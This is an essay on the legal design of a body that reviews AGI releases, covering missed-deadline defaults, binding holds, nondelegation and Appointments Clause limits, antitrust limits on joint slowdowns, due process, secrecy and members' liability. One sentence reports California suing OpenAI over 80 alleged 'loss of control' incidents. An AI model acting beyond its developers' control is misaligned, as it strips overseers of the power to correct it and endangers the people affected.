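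A fixed deadline protects developers from endless review, but its effect depends on what happens if the body misses it. Silence can count as consent or as refusal, and American drug law uses both rules. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. If silence counted as consent for Heron, the developer would gain by sending 100,000 pages on day 4, while the opposite rule would let an overworked body block a product without giving a reason. The best rule for a release is probably to treat a missed deadline as refusal, but allow one extension of 14 days and require the body to explain the delay publicly.

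A body with 14 voters could deadlock. A 7–7 vote falls short of the required eight, so Heron would stay unreleased, and the members who wanted that would have little reason to compromise. Giving the chair a casting vote would break the tie but let one person decide the closest cases. It would be better to vote next on a smaller release, say to 20 customers, and to send the case to a minister if that also fails. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority can bias a board towards inaction. When a body that reviews releases fails to act, the model may be released or withheld, so someone has to set the default beforehand.

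### Should the body be able to stop a release?

Heron's developer could ignore all this advice unless a contract or law required it to comply. Schuett and colleagues point out that a contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, but that the company can still break the contract and face only contractual liability. A developer that expected to earn billions might choose to pay. A contract may also allow overrides, for example by letting the company's directors reverse a decision if they reach the same majority as the board. Decisions by an internal board are difficult or impossible to make legally binding.

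A statute could go further by allowing a court to order a developer to hold or withdraw a model. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for published weights, which people around the world will have copied before a judge can review the case. A power to stop the release of weights therefore has to be used before they are published.

The main argument for this power is that the developer profits from the release while outsiders bear much of the risk. Punishment afterwards is a poor substitute when the harm is large or irreversible. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Winning the case would not undo those incidents. A rule that binds every developer also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of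 holding a model back.

Some developers now accept part of this argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it concluded that it couldn't do so safely. He may well mean it, but Anthropic would still make that decision itself, after selling shares to the public.

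One objection is that a body that can say no will do so too often. People blame a drug regulator much more readily for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, because the patients harmed by the delay are hard to identify. Members of an AGI body would face the same lopsided blame. They would also have great power over an industry, so companies might spend heavily to influence who sits on the body.

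The power to stop a release could also make developers less open. Employees may talk much less freely to an evaluator who can cancel two years of their work than to one who can only publish a report. The law partly solves this problem for bank supervisors by entitling them to see a bank's records without the bank's consent. METR and Transluce depend on developers to invite them. A body that can stop a release therefore also needs a legal right to documents and interviews. Otherwise, it may not get the information it needs to use that power well.

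The most serious objection is probably that developers could respond by keeping their strongest models for internal use. The power would therefore have to cover dangerous internal uses too, which would make it much more intrusive than a check on products.

On balance, a temporary power to stop seems justified for a short list of severe dangers, such as attacks on outsiders' computers or help with biological weapons. The body could hold a model for 30 days and renew the hold once. After that, only a court or an elected minister could extend it, and they would have to give reasons. For less severe dangers, comply or explain would be enough, provided the explanation came before the release. The same rule would apply to objections about who gains from AGI, since a body of fifteen has no mandate to stop a product on those grounds.

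## What does the law require of the body itself?

A developer that wants to lift a 30-day hold can argue in court that its model is safe, or that the body had no legal authority to order the hold. American horse-racing associations have made the second argument against their national regulator since 2021, with partial success. A body that could stop an AI release should expect the same challenge, so its founders need to know the legal source of its authority before it issues an order.

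### The source of the power

| Legal basis | What the body can decide | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whatever the developer agreed to, while the contract lasts | The parties; outsiders rarely can |
| Company charter | Matters inside one company | Shareholders, and sometimes a state attorney general |
| Industry association | Standards for members, with expulsion as the harshest penalty | Members, if it broke its own rules; rivals and governments, under competition law |
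| Statute | Whatever the law authorizes, including orders to companies that never agreed | Any company it rules against; others only if they can show an injury |
| Treaty | What governments agreed to | Governments; companies mostly through national law |

The panel that was to verify AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft was based on a contract, so the two companies could abolish it without anyone else's consent. A corporate charter gives only a few more people a say. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Being harmed by a model doesn't give someone this right.

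A treaty could cover several countries, but the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a ruling of the International Court of Justice didn't bind Texas courts unless Congress passed a law making it binding. An international AGI body would probably need a similar law before it could give orders to a developer in California.

So the body needs a statute to bind unwilling developers. American law also limits whom a statute can empower, which matters because several AI proposals rely on private reviewers. Hassabis suggested that labs voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release and that submission could later become mandatory, according to Business Standard. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act would be compulsory.

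### Brokers and racehorses

In American law, the private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private group unsupervised public power. Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's basic outline to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers negotiated wages and hours that also bound their smaller rivals. In 1940 it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers only proposed prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

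FINRA, the brokers' organization that Hassabis took as his model, had to defend itself on this point after it tried to expel a Utah firm, Alpine Securities. A FINRA panel had found that Alpine misused customers' money and ordered it to stop. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA later decided that the firm had broken this order more than 35,000 times and began an expedited process to expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have reviewed the expulsion only after it took effect, when Alpine might already have gone out of business.

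In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington issued a narrow, preliminary ruling that Alpine was likely to win on this point and that FINRA couldn't expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules to require SEC review before expulsion, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. A district judge later dismissed the rest of the case, holding that FINRA is a private entity and subordinate to the SEC.

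In 2025 the Supreme Court showed that light supervision of a private body can be enough. The Federal Communications Commission uses a private nonprofit to estimate what phone companies must pay into a fund. Challengers said the agency merely rubber-stamped these estimates. The Court answered that the estimates couldn't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

Horse racing is a harder case, because Congress authorized a private corporation to write and enforce national rules under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC couldn't question the corporation's policies, even on which horseshoes to allow, so an appeals court in New Orleans struck the arrangement down. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, accepted this change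 but held that the corporation's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional, because it could investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's permission. The FTC reviewed its actions only at the end, and a stable might settle before then to limit its losses.

An appeals court in Cincinnati had reached the opposite result in December 2025, partly because the FTC could write a rule requiring the corporation to ask permission first. The Congressional Research Service notes that parties from both cases and the federal government have asked the Supreme Court to step in.

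An AGI body would be wise to plan for the stricter view. A hold on a release resembles Alpine's expulsion because a later reversal can't restore the 30 days the developer lost. If a private body issues holds, a federal agency should have to confirm each one before it takes effect, perhaps within 24 hours, and should be able to rewrite the body's rules. An agency that approves every hold might satisfy the Supreme Court, but it would add little protection against mistakes.

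The planned Standards Authority avoids the doctrine as long as it has no government power, but then a developer can decline to join. If Congress made its standards compulsory, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be writing rules for their competitors, much as the big coal producers did. The horse-racing associations lost a similar argument because they hadn't shown that the corporation's directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors, which a small AI company would find much easier to show.

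### Could the body be part of the government?

Making the body a public agency would avoid the problem of private power, but the US Constitution also controls who may hold public power. People who hold a continuing federal position and exercise significant authority are "officers". The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, although Congress can leave the appointment of less senior officers to the president alone, a court or a department head. The fifteen-member body proposed earlier would break this rule if it could issue binding orders, because academies, associations and a lottery would choose its members.

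Keeping the body private may not exempt it from the Appointments Clause permanently. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the racing corporation's directors are officers because they make binding federal rules, whatever Congress calls them. The argument is strong, since the government could otherwise avoid constitutional limits by setting up a company. The New Orleans court rejected it on the ground that the corporation is private.

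A president might also dismiss members who displease him. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president can fire FTC commissioners without cause, and Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* predicts that the ruling will significantly reduce the independence of agencies like the FTC. A rule that the head of an American AI regulator can be removed only for misconduct would therefore be legally doubtful.

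The best American design is probably a mixed body that recommends a hold and a federal official with the power to order it. Members who only advise aren't officers, so academies and a lottery could still choose them. The official would answer to the president, which is a weakness. If the body published its recommendation before the official decided, everyone could at least see when the official had overruled it.

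An order against publishing a model's weights may also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. It is unsettled whether it also protects weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. If it does, the government would need an exceptionally strong reason to block publication in advance. A hold on a model that runs only on the developer's computers looks legally safer.

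European law has a similar rule about delegation. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community couldn't delegate broad discretion to private-law bodies. The Court has since been less strict about delegation to EU agencies. The AI Act fits the rule well because its scientific panel issues alerts and the Commission decides how to respond.

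### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Companies could try to avoid all this by agreeing on limits among themselves, but competition law restricts such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing and bare limits on output as illegal *per se*, which means they accept no justification for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

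Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output. The law firm thinks such an agreement would look very different from joint safety research in which each company still sets its own timetable. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court replied that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is harmful.

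Some specialists are more hopeful. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and favor competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. That could well be true of a catastrophe that would shut down the whole industry. The argument is harder to make for a modest danger, and the companies would have to persuade a judge after making the agreement. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs chose the wrong words and could have stressed common safety protocols, presenting slower releases only as a consequence.

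Setting standards together carries less legal risk than agreeing on the pace of development, though companies have abused standards too. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, and the association voted 394 to 390 against allowing plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the organizer of this effort had no immunity from competition law. In an earlier case, an engineering society was held liable for a safety letter that a volunteer from one manufacturer had helped to use against a rival's product. aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, sees the same danger in AI, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes.

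A 2004 law gives standards organizations some protection in antitrust suits. If they notify the government, courts apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and successful plaintiffs recover their actual losses instead of triple that amount. But the organization has to be open, balance different interests and offer appeals, so a standards authority run by its three largest members might not qualify. The law also doesn't protect the companies that take part. A similar law covers joint research, and Holland & Knight call its protection only partial.

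AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption in 2026. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver.

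Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, also thought existing law was enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break competition law. That statement covers sharing a warning about a new way to break into models, but probably not agreeing on a joint release date.

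The most concrete proposal is a narrow one from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill wasn't final on 1 December. There was no public sign by then that anyone had granted an exemption for a slowdown.

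Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026) point out in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched this service on 8 July 2026, but four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Such a letter also doesn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

European law is at least as strict. The Commission can act against a "concerted practice" without proving a formal agreement, and it fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean emissions better than the law required. So an agreement that limits safety work can also be illegal. EU law exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers, but the companies have to prove that their agreement qualifies.

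This is a good argument for an independent evaluation body. If a public official orders one developer to wait, there is no agreement between rivals. But the developers' nominee shouldn't see competitors' release plans, or developers could use the body to coordinate.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

When a government body takes away something a company is entitled to, the US Constitution usually requires notice, a chance to respond and an impartial decision. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), how much procedure is due depends on what the company stands to lose, how many mistakes extra safeguards would prevent, and how much those safeguards would burden the public. In an emergency, the hearing can follow the order. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous surface mining at once, because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An urgent hold on a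 model could work the same way, with a hearing within days.

The order must also give reasons that connect the evidence to the result. In 2024, American courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so legislators should define terms such as "severe danger" themselves. Judges still tend to respect an agency's technical findings.

A purely private association has lighter duties. Courts mostly ask whether it followed its own rules and acted in good faith. *Between Contract and Command* argues that this review is too limited when FINRA imposes a penalty as severe as expulsion, and that the SEC or a court should decide the case anew. The same rule would suit an AI body that could effectively shut a developer out of the market.

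Developers can seek judicial review more easily than outsiders can. A company can easily show that a refusal costs it money, but a software maintainer who fears that an approved agent will attack his project has to show a concrete injury that is at least imminent, and he may be one of millions at slight risk. In the EU, developers have a right to be heard, to see the file and to get reasons, while outsiders who want to challenge a decision addressed to somebody else also face a demanding test. A statute should therefore let outsiders submit evidence before an approval, when they don't yet need to sue.

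### When must meetings be open?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or a federal agency sets up or controls a group that includes outsiders to get its advice. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's work. The committee has to announce its meetings, normally hold them in public and make its papers available. It can close a session that would reveal trade secrets or classified information.

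This law would almost certainly cover an American version of the mixed advisory body. It doesn't cover a group made up entirely of federal officials, so the Super Intelligence Force is exempt if it adds no outside members. The law also doesn't apply to an auditor hired by a company under the White House Accord. An independent group isn't always covered just because the government asks for its opinion. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover an American Bar Association committee that advised the Justice Department on judicial candidates. A body that mainly makes decisions is also exempt, although other open-meeting rules may apply.

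The balance rule helps ethicists less than it seems to, because it doesn't reserve a seat for any profession and courts disagree about whether they can enforce it. To guarantee ethicists a seat, Congress would have to require one by law.

### Secrets and warnings

Developers will show the body their most valuable secrets only if it can keep them confidential. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authorization, and the freedom of information law exempts confidential business information from disclosure. Members of a private body are bound only by the agreements they sign and by ordinary trade-secret law. A workable rule is for the body to publish every finding about a model's behavior and put details that would help an attacker or a competitor in a confidential annex. The developer should have a fixed time to repair a security hole, after which the body can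 publish without the developer's consent.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential advice from a lawyer, is harder to preserve. A company that shows such advice to an outsider usually loses the protection, and most American appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a regulator. A victim suing the company could then obtain the advice. Congress lets banks give privileged papers to their supervisors without losing the privilege, and it could do the same for AI companies. In European competition cases, a company's communications with its in-house lawyers aren't privileged at all.

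Whistleblower laws often leave gaps in protection for the body's members. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who assess the most serious risks, but a visiting member isn't an employee. A federal law lets people confidentially disclose trade secrets to officials to report a suspected violation of the law. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law, so a member who reports the danger might not be covered. The EU's directive is broader and can protect contractors and volunteers.

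A member who learns of a serious danger may have no legal duty to warn anybody. American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976 for a psychotherapist whose patient threatened a particular woman, but an AI system could endanger people nobody can name. The founding document should therefore require a member to tell the chair and the developer at once, and a named government agency within 24 hours, even if a confidentiality agreement would otherwise forbid it.

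### Members who are sued

A body that approves a dangerous model may also have to pay damages. In 1984 William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery. He sued the American Association of Blood Banks, which had advised its members against an additional screening test. New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the association in 1996, because blood banks relied heavily on its standards and it should have foreseen the danger to patients. An AI standards body whose certificates everyone relied on could face a similar claim.

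Members' personal liability depends on the body's legal form. Courts have given FINRA and its officers immunity from damages for their regulatory work. Federal employees rarely pay for negligence at work, because the government takes their place in the lawsuit. Unpaid volunteers at a nonprofit have some protection under a 1997 law, but a member paid more than $500 a year loses it. Since an AGI body should pay its members, it should also promise to cover their legal costs and any damages, except for deliberate wrongdoing or recklessness. The money should come from insurance or a fund that no developer controls.

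A lawyer who sits as a member of the body should not also serve as its counsel, because a member has to judge each case impartially and counsel has to protect the body. If one person did both jobs, she might advise that a hold was lawful, vote for it, and then defend it against the developer's lawsuit. She would find it hard to tell the other members that her own vote had been a mistake. The developer might also call her as a witness, and American professional rules generally stop a lawyer from being an advocate and an important witness in the same trial. Her advice might also lose its legal privilege if nobody could separate it from her opinions as a member.

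The people who investigate a case should also be separate from those who decide it. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to do both, and the judge in Alpine's case rejected an objection to FINRA doing both. But in 2016 the Court held that a judge couldn't rule on a case in which, as district attorney, he had approved a prosecutor's request to seek the death penalty. An evaluating body can easily keep anyone who built the case against a developer from voting on it.

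### What the founding document should contain

| Clause | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Names the law behind each power and the official who must confirm a hold | A court cancels the hold because a private group issued it |
| States who appoints and removes members | A developer challenges every vote by an improperly appointed member |
| Closes the list of voters before the agenda is public | A company packs the meeting |
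| Bars members from sharing developers' release plans | Rivals use the body to coordinate |
| Guarantees notice, a prompt hearing, written reasons and an appeal | A developer loses months to an error nobody corrects |
| Lets outsiders submit evidence before an approval | Only developers can influence the decision |
| Opens meetings and findings by default, with a confidential annex | Secrecy hides weak decisions, or publication helps attackers |
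| Gives access to documents and, if the statute allows, preserves privilege | Developers withhold legal advice for fear of lawsuits |
| Requires members to report serious dangers and protects them when they do | A member stays silent because of a confidentiality agreement |
| Covers members' legal costs from an independent fund | The threat of a lawsuit decides the vote |
| Separates voting members, investigators and counsel | A lawyer judges her own advice |
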